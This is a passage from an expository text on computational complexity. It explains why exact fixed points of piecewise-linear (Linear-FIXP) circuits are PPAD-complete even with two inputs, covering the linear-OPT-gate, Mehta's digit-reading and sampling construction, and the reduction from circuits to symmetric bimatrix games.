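A circuit can still have irrational fixed points. The identity function, for instance, fixes every point of the cube. But the circuit always has a rational fixed point too. This isn't true of 1 − x·x, which has only irrational fixed points and whose curved graph has no linear pieces to search.

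If all the fixed points are short fractions and we already have a strong approximation, rounding can replace the linear program. Two different fractions with denominators at most D differ by at least 1/D², so a good enough approximation is close to only one such fraction. Continued fractions can be used to find it quickly. For example, the fraction nearest to 0.66 with a denominator of at most 3 is 2/3. The linear program is more useful here because it needs only a weak approximation.

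Etessami and Yannakakis prove their theorem for a broader class of piecewise-linear functions. They require only a fast algorithm that finds the piece containing a given point by comparing linear expressions, and outputs that piece's formula. The theorem therefore covers functions defined by a program that computes their values at the points of a huge grid, with linear interpolation in between. It also covers simple stochastic games, in which two players move a token around a graph and some moves are random.

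### Two-player equilibria as fixed points

We can apply the theorem to bimatrix games using the function from the previous section, which is piecewise linear and has the equilibria as its fixed points. It adds each action's payoff to its probability and then subtracts a threshold t. If a player uses two actions with probability 1/2 each, and the actions earn 0.4 and 0.1 against the opponent's current strategy, the totals are 0.9 and 0.6. Subtracting t = 0.25 from each makes them sum to 1 and gives the new strategy, (0.65, 0.35).

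For totals h₁, …, hₘ, the new probabilities are max(hⱼ − t, 0), where t is the only number that makes them add up to 1. For the totals (1.4, 0.2), the threshold t is 0.4 and the new strategy is (1, 0). Geometrically, the function projects the totals onto the simplex, moving them to the nearest point whose coordinates are probabilities that add up to 1.

The circuit finds t as the largest of the numbers (Sₖ − 1)/k, where Sₖ is the sum of the k largest totals. For (0.9, 0.6), the candidates are −0.1 and 0.25, so t = 0.25. This works because the positive values of hⱼ − t add up to 1. If exactly l totals exceed t, then Sₗ − lt = 1, so t is one of the candidates. For any k, the k largest values of hⱼ − t add up to at most 1, so Sₖ − kt ≤ 1 and no candidate exceeds t.

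Every fixed point is an equilibrium, because the actions with positive probability all earn t and no action earns more. Conversely, every equilibrium is a fixed point. Suppose a player earns r in equilibrium. Each action that this player uses earns exactly r, and the player's other actions earn at most r. Subtracting r from the totals and replacing negative results with 0 therefore gives back the old probabilities, which add up to 1. Only one threshold makes the results add up to 1, so t = r and the player's strategy stays unchanged.

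Linear-FIXP gates can compute this function for a two-player game, so the two-stage method shows that finding an exact equilibrium is in PPAD. The linear piece determines which actions have positive probability after the projection. The difficult step is therefore selecting the actions, which happens in the first stage, and the linear program then computes their exact probabilities.

The same argument works for polymatrix games but not for general three-player games, where the payoffs contain products of probabilities. A polymatrix game is a many-player game on a graph in which each player plays one action against all neighbours and adds up the payoffs.

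An exact equilibrium can provide information that an approximate one cannot, such as its index. In a bimatrix game without accidental ties, each equilibrium has index +1 or −1, and the indices sum to +1. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, showed that in such games the Lemke–Howson algorithm gives a directed graph in which an equilibrium of index +1 is an end with no outgoing edge. Finding such an equilibrium is complete for PPADS, the variant of PPAD that accepts only ends of this type. They also note that a weak approximation does not in general reveal the index.

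### Why PPAD equals Linear-FIXP

The two-stage method shows that everything in Linear-FIXP is in PPAD. For the other direction, Etessami and Yannakakis used the theorem of Chen, Deng and Teng that finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete. Every problem in PPAD therefore reduces to finding such an equilibrium, which in turn reduces to finding a fixed point of the circuit that computes the projection function.

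This proof reduces from games already known to be hard, so it cannot be used to show independently that games are hard. It also does not establish how many inputs a hard circuit needs, because the number of inputs grows with the number of actions. Mehta's direct proof resolves both issues.

### Using the method for other problems

Researchers still use exact equilibria of polymatrix games to place new problems in PPAD. *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks* (2026) deals with firms that compete on price in a network of markets. Its proof of PPAD membership restricts prices to a fine grid, which gives a finite polymatrix game. An exact equilibrium of this game is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, even when firms can switch to prices between grid points.

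*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) also uses the two-stage pattern, for games that unfold over several moves. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of strategies at random and privately recommends to each player their strategy from it, and no player gains by disobeying. The paper's algorithm first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, uses it to select a short list of strategy combinations, and then computes exact probabilities for them.

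Each new application needs its own rounding argument, and some of these arguments are difficult. In a market, a tiny change in prices can completely change what a buyer wants, so nearly correct prices may be little help in finding the correct purchases. Vazirani and Yannakakis needed several technical lemmas to deal with this when they proved in 2011 that finding an equilibrium for a class of markets is in PPAD.

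The main alternative was to write the problem as a linear complementarity problem, a system of linear inequalities in which certain nonnegative quantities are paired and at least one in each pair must be zero. Lemke's algorithm follows a path through such a system, but the path can go to infinity without reaching a solution. Each proof has to rule this out, which became harder as the markets became more general.

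### A circuit for the step function

Many existence proofs in economics are simpler than these membership proofs: every player or buyer chooses a best option given what the others do, and then a fixed point theorem is applied. Turning such a proof directly into a circuit would require gates that solve optimization problems. But the best option can jump as the others' choices change, whereas the output of a Linear-FIXP circuit is continuous.

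Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues get around this by starting with the step function H, which is 1 when x > 0, 0 when x < 0, and any value from 0 to 1 when x = 0. No Linear-FIXP circuit can compute H for all x, but a circuit can include an additional variable z in [0, 1] that must equal H(x) at every fixed point. The circuit outputs z as the value of H(x) and replaces z with clip(z + x), the sum clipped to [0, 1].

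At a fixed point, z = clip(z + x). If x is positive, z must be 1, since otherwise clip(z + x) would exceed z. If x is negative, z must be 0. If x = 0, any z works.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call such a construction a pseudo-circuit. It has auxiliary inputs and outputs, and its answer needs to be correct only when each auxiliary output equals the corresponding auxiliary input. This is enough to prove membership in PPAD because we can add the auxiliary inputs and outputs to those of the whole circuit. At any fixed point of the whole circuit, each auxiliary output then equals its input, so every pseudo-circuit gives a correct answer.

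In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second players show heads. The first player's best reply is p = H(2q − 1), and the second player's is q = H(1 − 2p). Replacing each step function H with its pseudo-circuit gives exactly the projection function for this game.

### The linear-OPT-gate

The linear-OPT-gate extends this idea from the step function to a class of optimization problems. It finds a point x that minimizes a convex function f subject to Ax ≤ b, with every coordinate of x between −R and R. The rest of the circuit may compute b and the parameters of f, but the matrix A must be constant. The gradient of f must be piecewise-linear, so f can be linear or quadratic.

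Inside the gate, x is an auxiliary variable. Let v be the gradient of f at x, and let aᵢ be the i-th row of A. For each constraint, a step function computes μᵢ = H(aᵢ·x − bᵢ), which is 1 if x violates the constraint and 0 if x satisfies it with room to spare. The gate replaces x with

x − εv − Aᵀμ,

and clips each coordinate to the range from −R to R. The term −εv is a small step that decreases f, and −Aᵀμ moves x back from the constraints it violates.

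For example, suppose we want the largest x with x ≤ b, where b lies strictly between −R and R. This means minimizing −x, whose gradient is −1, so the gate replaces x with x + ε − H(x − b). With ε = 1/10, x moves up by 1/10 if it is below b and down by 9/10 if it is above b, unless clipping shortens the step. The only fixed point is x = b, where the step function H takes the value 1/10 and cancels ε. If ε were 2, a point above b would move up by 1, and the gate would have a false fixed point at x = R.

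Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove in two steps that the gate is correct. The first step shows that a fixed point x that satisfies the constraints is optimal. Suppose for simplicity that x is not at the edge of the box, so that εv + Aᵀμ = 0. For any other point w that satisfies the constraints,

εv·(w − x) = Σᵢ μᵢ aᵢ·(x − w) ≥ 0.

The last inequality holds because μᵢ can be positive only if aᵢ·x = bᵢ, while aᵢ·w is at most bᵢ. Moving from x towards w therefore does not initially decrease f, so f(w) ≥ f(x) because f is convex.

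The second step shows that a point violating the constraints cannot be a fixed point. Each constraint that x violates contributes with full strength, μᵢ = 1. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the correction moves x by more than some positive number γ, which depends only on A, towards the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints x violates or only just meets. The gradient step can counteract this by at most εK, where K is an upper bound on the gradient's length. With ε = γ/K, the gradient step cannot cancel the correction. A number γ with polynomially many bits is enough, so constructing the gate takes polynomial time.

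The same group had already built a similar gate for FIXP, and Høgh's *Complexity of Total Search Problems* (2023) presents both. The FIXP gate multiplies the gradient by a computed quantity that depends on x, which makes the constraints easier to enforce. A Linear-FIXP circuit cannot perform this multiplication, so the new gate uses the constant ε instead.

The matrix A must stay constant for a similar reason. If an entry of A could be a number a between 1 and 2 computed by the circuit, the smallest x with ax ≥ 1 would be 1/a, so the circuit could divide. It could then compute the function 2/a on the interval from 1 to 2, whose only fixed point is √2, but Linear-FIXP circuits always have a rational fixed point.

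### Problems that the gate places in PPAD

In a bimatrix game, each player's best reply solves a linear program. The constraints require only that the probabilities be nonnegative and add up to 1, and the gradient consists of the payoffs, which are linear in the opponent's probabilities. Two linear-OPT-gates, each taking the other's output as input, therefore form a circuit whose fixed points are the game's equilibria.

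The same approach gives short proofs that many other problems are in PPAD. Some of these results were already known, and others were new in the paper by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues.

| Area | Exact problem in PPAD | Known before the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Nash equilibria of bimatrix and polymatrix games | Yes |
| Games | Equilibria of games with concave payoffs whose gradients are piecewise-linear | Special cases |
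| Games | ε-proper equilibria, in which a worse action must be much less likely than a better one | For bimatrix and polymatrix games |
| Traffic | Equilibria of network congestion games with piecewise-linear delays | For linear delays |
| Markets | Market equilibria in which each good adds separately to a buyer's utility, with diminishing returns in linear pieces | Yes, if the input lists every piece |
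| Auctions | Pacing equilibria, in which bidders with budgets scale their bids in second-price auctions | Yes |
| Fair division | Envy-free cake cutting with piecewise-constant values | Implicitly |
| Fair division | Rental harmony, the division of rooms and rent without envy | No |

The gate also handles some inputs too large to list. For example, a short Boolean circuit can describe a utility function with exponentially many linear pieces. A linear complementarity problem would need a variable for each piece, so writing it down would take exponential time. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues instead build a pseudo-circuit that evaluates the Boolean circuit and interpolates between its values.

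Others have since used the gate for new problems. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) uses it to find lotteries in which no participant prefers another's chances and no alternative would make someone better off without hurting anyone else. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) applies it to two-player stochastic games where players take turns and future payoffs count for less. The resulting strategies depend only on the current position.

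### When the exact solutions are irrational

A small change to a problem can make all its exact solutions irrational, and the exact problem then cannot be in PPAD. Suppose two people with identical tastes divide a cake, the interval from 0 to 1, with a single cut. If they value the cake at a constant rate of 1/2 on the left half and 3/2 on the right half, the fair cut is at 2/3. If their rate at position t is 2t instead, the part to the left of a cut at s is worth s², so the fair cut is at 1/√2. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that exact division into single pieces is PPAD-complete when values are piecewise constant.

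Similarly, in auctions, pacing equilibria with budgets can be rational, but if bidders must instead earn a minimum return on their spending, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with two bidders and three items in which one price has to be (5 + √5)/2. With budgets, a change of variables removes the products of prices and quantities, but this does not work for the return constraints. The exact problem with return constraints is in FIXP instead.

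*Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) uses the linear-OPT-gate to show that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD for auctions whose exact equilibria may all be irrational. The circuit cannot compute a certain product, so the proof replaces it with a value rounded in one direction, which a piecewise-linear pseudo-circuit can produce. The rounding error affects only the condition that bidders scale their bids up as far as their constraints allow, which the definition of an approximate equilibrium already relaxes.

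## Why is it PPAD-hard even with two inputs?

Finding a fixed point of a Linear-FIXP circuit is exactly as hard as End-of-Line, even when the circuit has only two inputs. Mehta proved that the two-input case is hard by turning any instance of the grid colouring problem into a circuit whose fixed points all lie in trichromatic squares.

The problem can be hard with only two inputs because each input is a number, and n binary digits are enough to distinguish 2ⁿ positions. A circuit that can read these digits can behave differently in each cell of a grid with about 4ⁿ cells. Most of the proof deals with reading the digits, because the gates compute only continuous functions, while a digit switches abruptly between 0 and 1 as the input varies.

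### Turning colours into moves

Mehta constructs a function F on the continuous square [0, 2ⁿ − 1]², which contains the coloured grid. As in the grid colouring problem, each colour stands for a move:

| Colour | Move | Output bits equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | Δ₁⁻ and Δ₂⁻ |
| 1 | (1, 0) | Δ₁⁺ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | Δ₂⁺ |

The last column shows how the colouring circuit encodes a colour in its four output bits, Δ₁⁺, Δ₁⁻, Δ₂⁺ and Δ₂⁻. The corresponding move is (Δ₁⁺ − Δ₁⁻, Δ₂⁺ − Δ₂⁻).

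Equal amounts of the three moves cancel, but if one colour is missing, the other two moves cannot cancel in any proportion. For example, colour 0 moves a point down, and only colour 2 can offset that.

The lecture slides *PPAD-hardness for Two-Player Games*, also by Mehta, start with a natural way to extend these moves from the grid points to the whole square. They cut each unit square into the same two triangles as in the walk through the grid. Any point q in a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, and it moves by the same weighted average of the corners' moves. This gives a continuous, piecewise-linear function. Its fixed points are exactly the centres of the trichromatic triangles, because the three moves cancel only if all are present with equal weight.

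This would prove the theorem if a small circuit could compute the function. But to find the move at q, the circuit has to determine which triangle contains q. The obvious method is to round the coordinates of q down to whole numbers and pass their binary digits to the colouring circuit. Rounding down is discontinuous at every whole number, even though the function itself is continuous.

### Reading the digits of a coordinate

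Mehta's circuit reads the binary digits of a coordinate from the highest to the lowest. It starts with x equal to the coordinate. For i = n − 1, n − 2, …, 0, it computes

bᵢ = min{max{(x − 2ⁱ)L² + 1, 0}, 1}

and then replaces x with x − 2ⁱbᵢ. The constant L is a power of 2 greater than 16. L = 32 is enough for a grid of any size, so the examples below use L² = 1024.

The formula follows the usual method for writing a number in binary, which checks whether 2ⁱ fits into what is left and subtracts it if it does. But it replaces the yes-or-no check with a steep ramp, so bᵢ is 0 when x ≤ 2ⁱ − 1/L², 1 when x ≥ 2ⁱ, and rises from 0 to 1 in between.

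Here are the results for three numbers with two digits each:

| Coordinate | b₁ | x after subtracting 2b₁ | b₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2.9995 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.488 |
| 1.9995 | 0.488 | 1.0235 | 1 |

For 2.3, the circuit correctly finds the digits 1 and 0, which represent the whole number 2. For 2.9995, the digits should be the same, but the formula gives b₀ = (0.9995 − 1)·1024 + 1 = 0.488, which is not a binary digit. The last row shows that an error in a high digit can also affect the lower ones, since the circuit subtracts 0.976 from x when it should subtract nothing.

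A number is poorly positioned if it lies less than 1/L² below a whole number. A point is poorly positioned if at least one of its coordinates is. All other numbers and points are well positioned.

The circuit reads every well-positioned number correctly. Let m be the whole part of the number and f the remaining fraction, which is at most 1 − 1/L². If m ≥ 2ⁿ⁻¹, the highest digit should be 1, and the formula gives 1. Otherwise m is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, so the number is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1/L², and the formula correctly gives 0. In both cases the circuit subtracts a whole number, which leaves f unchanged, so the remainder is also well positioned and the same argument applies to the next digit.

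No other formula could avoid such failures altogether. The lowest digit of the whole part is 0 for 0.5 and 1 for 1.5. A circuit that outputs these values must also output 1/2 somewhere in between, because it is continuous. Increasing L makes the strips of poorly positioned numbers narrower but never removes them.

We can place the strips just above or just below the whole numbers. Mehta's slides leave out the "+ 1" in the formula, which puts the strips just above, so the circuit reads 2 as 01, or 1. With the "+ 1", the circuit reads whole numbers correctly and fails only in the strips just below them.

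### Running the colouring circuit on these digits

The next part of the circuit simulates the colouring circuit, again using min, max and 1 − a for "and", "or" and "not". For a well-positioned point p, it therefore computes the colour of the lower left corner of the cell containing p, which is the grid point obtained by rounding both coordinates of p down.

If p is poorly positioned, some of the digits may be fractions. The operations min, max and 1 − a keep numbers between 0 and 1 within that range, so each coordinate of the resulting move still lies between −1 and 1, but nothing else about the move is guaranteed.

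In particular, the move can be (0, 0) even where a colour is missing. Suppose that a single digit b distinguishes a cell of colour 1, where b = 0, from a neighbouring cell of colour 0, where b = 1. The colouring circuit could compute its outputs as follows:

- Δ₁⁺ = not b
- Δ₁⁻ = b
- Δ₂⁺ = b and not b
- Δ₂⁻ = b

The third output is always 0 when b is 0 or 1, so the colours are correct. But at b = 1/2, all four outputs are 1/2 and the move is (0, 0). If F used this move directly, it would have a fixed point between the two cells, with no point of colour 2 nearby. Finding such a fixed point would not help solve the colouring problem.

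### Averaging sixteen samples

Mehta's circuit prevents this by computing the move at 16 points close to p and taking the average. The samples lie on a diagonal:

pʲ = p + (j − 1)·(1/L, 1/L), for j = 1, …, 16.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou introduced this kind of averaging in their work on games, and Mehta uses a later version by Chen, Deng and Teng. The proof that it works has three parts.

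**At most two samples are poorly positioned.** The first coordinates of neighbouring samples differ by 1/L, and those of the first and last samples differ by 15/L. The strips of poorly positioned numbers are 1/L² wide, so two first coordinates cannot lie in the same strip. The gaps between strips are 1 − 1/L² wide, which is greater than 15/L, so two first coordinates cannot lie in different strips either. Therefore, at most one sample has a poorly positioned first coordinate. The same is true of the second coordinate, so at most two samples are poorly positioned.

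This is why the samples lie on a diagonal. In a horizontal row, all 16 would share the same second coordinate, and a single poorly positioned value could spoil them all. In a 4 × 4 array, one row and one column could fail together, spoiling seven samples.

**The samples round down to corners of a single unit square.** Let q be p with both coordinates rounded down. Each coordinate increases by less than 1 from the first sample to the last, so it passes at most one whole number. The samples therefore round down to at most three corners of the unit square with q at its lower left: q at first, the corner to the right of q or above it once one coordinate has passed a whole number, and the corner diagonally opposite q once both have.

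**The moves cannot cancel if a colour is missing.** Let W₀, W₁ and W₂ be the numbers of well-positioned samples with colours 0, 1 and 2. These samples contribute W₁ − W₀ to the first coordinate of the total move and W₂ − W₀ to the second. The poorly positioned samples can add or subtract at most 2 in each coordinate. If the total is zero, W₁ and W₂ must therefore each be within 2 of W₀. Now suppose that a colour is missing:

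- If W₀ = 0, then W₁ and W₂ are at most 2, so there are at most 4 well-positioned samples.
- If W₁ = 0, then W₀ is at most 2 and W₂ is at most 4, so there are at most 6.
- If W₂ = 0, there are likewise at most 6.

At least 14 samples are well positioned, so all three colours must appear. These colours come only from the corners of one unit square, so that square is trichromatic.

Nine samples would be enough for this argument, because at least seven of them would be well positioned. The original version, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, needed far more. It averaged over 41³ = 68,921 points in a three-dimensional cube, according to Chen and Deng's *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* (2005).

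### An example

The 4 × 4 grid used earlier to illustrate the grid colouring problem has only one trichromatic square, the central one. Its corners (1, 1) and (1, 2) have colour 1, (2, 1) has colour 2 and (2, 2) has colour 0. With L = 32, the samples for p = (1.85, 1.70) are:

| Samples | First of these | Last of these | Rounded down | Colour | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (1.850, 1.700) | (1.975, 1.825) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) |
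| 6 to 10 | (2.006, 1.856) | (2.131, 1.981) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 11 to 16 | (2.163, 2.013) | (2.319, 2.169) | (2, 2) | 0 | (−1, −1) |

All 16 samples are well positioned. Their moves add up to (−1, −1), so the average is (−1/16, −1/16), and F moves p only slightly, to (1.7875, 1.6375). At (1.2, 1.3), by contrast, all the samples round down to (1, 1), and F moves the point a whole step to the right.

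The moves almost cancel at (1.85, 1.70), but they cannot cancel completely while all 16 samples are well positioned, because that would take equal numbers of samples of each of the three colours, and 16 is not divisible by 3. Every fixed point must therefore have at least one poorly positioned sample, whose fractional digits allow the moves to cancel, although such digits could also have created false fixed points.

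Over most of the square, F shifts points by fixed multiples of 1/16. All its fixed points lie in narrow strips where the shift changes rapidly. With L = 32, these strips cover about 3% of the square. In the example, every fixed point is close to (1.84, 1.69), where each colour accounts for about a third of the samples.

### The complete circuit

The whole construction has six steps:

1. Compute the 16 samples from the inputs p₁ and p₂.
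2. Read the n binary digits of both coordinates of each sample.
3. Run 16 copies of the colouring circuit on these digits, using min, max and 1 − a.
4. Compute each sample's move from the four outputs of its copy, and clip both coordinates to the range from −1 to 1.
5. Average the 16 moves to get a move (r₁, r₂).
6. Output p₁ + r₁ and p₂ + r₂, both clipped to the range from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

The clipping in the last step ensures that F maps the square to itself. Rescaling then gives a function on the unit square:

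F′(λ₁, λ₂) = F((2ⁿ − 1)λ₁, (2ⁿ − 1)λ₂) / (2ⁿ − 1).

The reduction is useful only if the circuit is not too large. Step 2 reads n digits from each of 32 coordinates, with fewer than ten gates per digit, so it takes fewer than 320n gates. In step 3, each gate of the colouring circuit becomes at most four arithmetic gates in each of the 16 copies, or at most 64 in total. The other steps take a few hundred gates, whatever the size of the grid. The largest constants are about 2ⁿL², so each takes about n + 10 bits to write when L = 32.

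The new circuit's size is therefore polynomial in the size of the colouring circuit. For example, if n = 100 and the colouring circuit has 10,000 gates, the new circuit has fewer than 700,000 gates, while the grid has about 10⁶⁰ points.

### Ruling out fixed points on the boundary

Clipping can create false fixed points only on the boundary, so the average move is zero at any fixed point p strictly inside the square. By the sampling argument, p then lies in a trichromatic square.

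A point on the right edge, however, would stay in place if its average move pointed directly to the right. The boundary rules of the colouring problem prevent this, because they allow the well-positioned samples on each edge only certain colours:

| Position of p | Possible colours | Effect of F |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom edge | 2 | Moves p up |
| Left edge, above the bottom corner | 1, and also 2 if p₂ < 1 | Moves p right or up |
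| Right edge, above the bottom corner | 0, and also 2 if p₂ < 1 | Moves p left or up |
| Top edge, between the corners | 0, and also 1 if p₁ < 1 | Moves p down or right |

The second colour appears near a corner because a sample just above the bottom edge rounds down to a point on that edge, and the same happens at the left edge.

On the bottom edge, at least 14 samples contribute +1 to the second coordinate of the total move, and the poorly positioned ones can subtract at most 2, so that coordinate is positive and p moves up.

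The right edge has two cases. If at least three well-positioned samples have colour 0, they contribute at most −3 to the first coordinate. The poorly positioned samples can add at most 2, so p moves left. Otherwise, at most two well-positioned samples have colour 0 and at least 12 have colour 2. The second coordinate is then at least 12 − 2 − 2 = 8, so p moves up. It has room to move up because samples of colour 2 occur only when p₂ < 1.

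Similar counts work for the left and top edges. On every edge, F moves p in a direction that the boundary doesn't block, so p is not a fixed point. All fixed points of F therefore lie strictly inside the square, and each lies in a trichromatic unit square.

In *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) use a wider border in their version of the proof. They place the original grid in the middle of a larger one and extend the boundary colours over a border of fixed width, so a point in the central region can make a full move in any direction without reaching the edge.

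### From a fixed point back to the grid

Given a fixed point λ of F′, we multiply it by 2ⁿ − 1 to get a fixed point of F, then round both coordinates down. The result is the lower left corner of a trichromatic square, which solves the original colouring problem. We can round here, although the circuit could not, because an ordinary program carries out this step.

A trichromatic square need not contain a fixed point. The samples cover at most three corners of a square, and when they cover three, these include the lower left and upper right. If these two corners have colour 0 and the other two have colours 1 and 2, the square is trichromatic, but the samples never include all three colours at once. Mehta notes that the three colours around a fixed point always form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs along the rising diagonal. The walk through the grid ends in the same kind of triangle.

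The reduction still works without the missing fixed points, because it only has to turn every fixed point into a solution. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, so the construction also gives another proof that every grid coloured according to the boundary rules has a trichromatic square.

### Two inputs are enough

The reduction relies on the hardness of the grid colouring problem in the plane, which *On the Complexity of 2D Discrete Fixed Point Problem* (Chen and Deng, 2006) established. The older three-dimensional result would have given circuits with three inputs.

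Mehta's slides show how to embed an End-of-Line graph in the plane. Each node has two rows of a huge grid, one for the path entering the node and one for the path leaving it. Each possible edge from a node u to a node v has its own column, which connects the outgoing row of u to the incoming row of v. A small circuit can evaluate the successor and predecessor circuits to determine whether a path passes through a given grid point, and in which direction. It can also detect a crossing and reroute the two paths there. It can therefore colour any point without computing the whole path.

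Since finding a fixed point is also in PPAD for any number of inputs, the result is an equality:

2D-Linear-FIXP = PPAD.

The problem is also PPAD-hard for any larger fixed number of inputs, because we can add inputs that the circuit ignores and outputs that are always 0. With a single input, binary search finds a fixed point quickly, so the hardness starts at two inputs. The problem remains in PPAD when there are more.

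It also follows that 2D-Linear-FIXP equals Linear-FIXP, so a fixed-point problem with a thousand inputs reduces to one with two. The reduction first turns the search for a fixed point into an End-of-Line problem, then lays out the path on a grid, and finally builds a new circuit from the grid's colours. The new circuit may need many more gates and much longer constants than the original.

### What the proof adds to earlier ones

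Etessami and Yannakakis proved hardness by reducing from the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, and their circuits needed more inputs for larger games. Mehta's proof needs only two inputs. Because it starts from a discrete problem, it can also serve as the first half of a new proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard.

Most of the ingredients were already in the earlier work on games. As Chen and Deng describe it, the reduction by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou represents a point in a cube by three probabilities in a game. Small groups of players extract the binary digits of these probabilities, simulate the logic gates and average the moves at the sampled points. Other players ensure that the average move is very close to zero in any equilibrium.

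In that construction every arithmetic operation has a small error, and the group of players that compares two numbers is unreliable when the numbers are nearly equal. Averaging has to deal with both problems. In a Linear-FIXP circuit the arithmetic is exact, so only reading the digits can fail, and the proof is much shorter.

Mehta acknowledges that the earlier constructions could also have yielded the two-input theorem. These use circuits with feedback loops, in which a gate's output can affect its own input, and each gate needs to be only approximately correct. But the loops only connect the outputs back to the inputs, and Linear-FIXP gates can simulate all the other operations. Cutting the loops would therefore leave a circuit much like Mehta's, with the fixed-point condition replacing the feedback.

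Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues extended the theorem to circuits with truncated gates, which are more restricted. They combined it with their simulation of ordinary gates by truncated ones, and concluded that finding a fixed point is still PPAD-complete for truncated circuits with two inputs.

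## How is a circuit turned into a two-player game?

Mehta turns a Linear-FIXP circuit into a bimatrix game with one action for each max gate and one extra action. In an equilibrium, one player plays the gates' actions with probabilities proportional to the gates' outputs at a fixed point. Dividing these probabilities by the probability of the extra action gives the outputs, and hence a fixed point. Finding a fixed point is PPAD-hard even with two inputs, so finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-hard too.

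We can do the whole construction by hand for the function F(λ) = 1 − λ on [0, 1], whose only fixed point is 1/2.

### Writing a max gate as inequalities

The first step is to rewrite every max gate so that one of its inputs is 0:

max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a).

This takes two addition gates and one scaling gate, but no extra max gates. Each max gate now computes x = max(0, L), where L is its other input. Only additions and scalings lie between one max gate and the next, so L is a linear expression in the circuit's inputs and the outputs of earlier max gates, possibly with a constant term.

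The equation x = max(0, L) is equivalent to three conditions:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ L
- x(x − L) = 0

The two inequalities make x at least as large as the maximum, and the last condition makes it equal to 0 or L.

Mehta also clips every output τ of the circuit to [0, 1]. With one input of each max gate equal to 0, the clipped output is max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − τ)), which takes an inner and an outer max gate. For F(λ) = 1 − λ, we have 1 − τ = λ, so the circuit's only max gates are

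x₁ = max(0, λ) and x₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁).

If λ = 0.3, for example, then x₁ = 0.3 and the output is x₂ = 0.7.

### Feeding the outputs back into the inputs

At a fixed point, each input equals the corresponding output. We can therefore replace every input in the conditions with the output variable that it must equal. In the example, λ becomes x₂, and the conditions are

- x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁(x₁ − x₂) = 0;
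- x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 0.

This is a linear complementarity problem (LCP). In matrix form, the task is to find x ≥ 0 with Mx ≥ b and xᵢ(Mx − b)ᵢ = 0 for every i. Here M has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and b = (0, 1).

If x₁ were 0, then x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 would force x₂ to be 0, contradicting x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. So x₁ is positive, which means x₁ = x₂. Then x₂ is also positive, so x₁ + x₂ = 1. The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1/2, which gives the fixed point λ = 1/2.

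The solutions of the LCP correspond one-to-one to the fixed points. In any solution, all the gates compute correctly and the outputs equal the inputs, so the output variables form a fixed point. Conversely, evaluating the circuit at a fixed point gives the value of every variable, so each fixed point has exactly one solution.

If we knew which max gates output 0, we would only have to solve linear equations and inequalities, but with m such gates there are 2ᵐ possibilities. Finding an equilibrium is hard for a similar reason, since the hard part is finding which actions have positive probability.

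### The symmetric game

A game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and the payoffs depend only on what they choose, not on who chooses it. If A and B are the two players' payoff matrices, this means B = Aᵀ. Nash proved that every such game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same mixed strategy.

Mehta builds a symmetric game with m + 1 actions from an LCP with m variables. The payoff matrix S has four parts:

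- the entries of −M, when both players choose gates' actions;
- bᵢ + 1, for choosing gate i's action against the extra action;
- 0, for choosing the extra action against a gate's action;
- 1, when both players choose the extra action.

For F(λ) = 1 − λ, a player's payoffs are:

| Own action | Other plays gate 1 | Other plays gate 2 | Other plays extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate 1** | −1 | 1 | 1 |
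| **Gate 2** | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Extra** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both players choose gate i's action with probability uᵢ and the extra action with probability t. The extra action earns t, and gate i's action earns −(Mu)ᵢ + bᵢt + t. If t is positive, we can set xᵢ = uᵢ/t. Gate i's action then earns more than the extra action by

bᵢt − (Mu)ᵢ = t(Lᵢ − xᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the gate's input after the outputs have been fed back. A gate's action is therefore better than the extra action exactly when the value xᵢ is below Lᵢ.

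In a symmetric equilibrium with t > 0, the extra action must be a best reply, so no other action has a higher payoff and xᵢ ≥ Lᵢ for every gate. If xᵢ is positive, gate i's action must have the same payoff as the extra action, so xᵢ = Lᵢ. These are the conditions of the LCP. Conversely, any solution x of the LCP gives a symmetric equilibrium if we divide x₁, …, xₘ, 1 by their sum.

In the example, x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 gives the strategy (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Against it, all three actions earn 1/2:

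- gate 1: −1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1/2
- gate 2: −1/4 − 1/4 + 2·(1/2) = 1/2
- extra: 1·(1/2) = 1/2

Dividing the second probability by the third gives back λ = 1/2.

### Why the extra action always has positive probability

We cannot recover a fixed point if t = 0, so Mehta has to prove that no symmetric equilibrium has t = 0. If one did, the extra action would earn 0, so every action with positive probability would have to earn at least 0. Gate i's action would earn −(Mu)ᵢ.

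We start with the outer clipping gates, for which the inequality is always x_inner + x_outer ≥ 1, so the payoff for such a gate's action is −(u_inner + u_outer). This is negative if u_outer is positive, so the outer gates' actions must all have probability 0.

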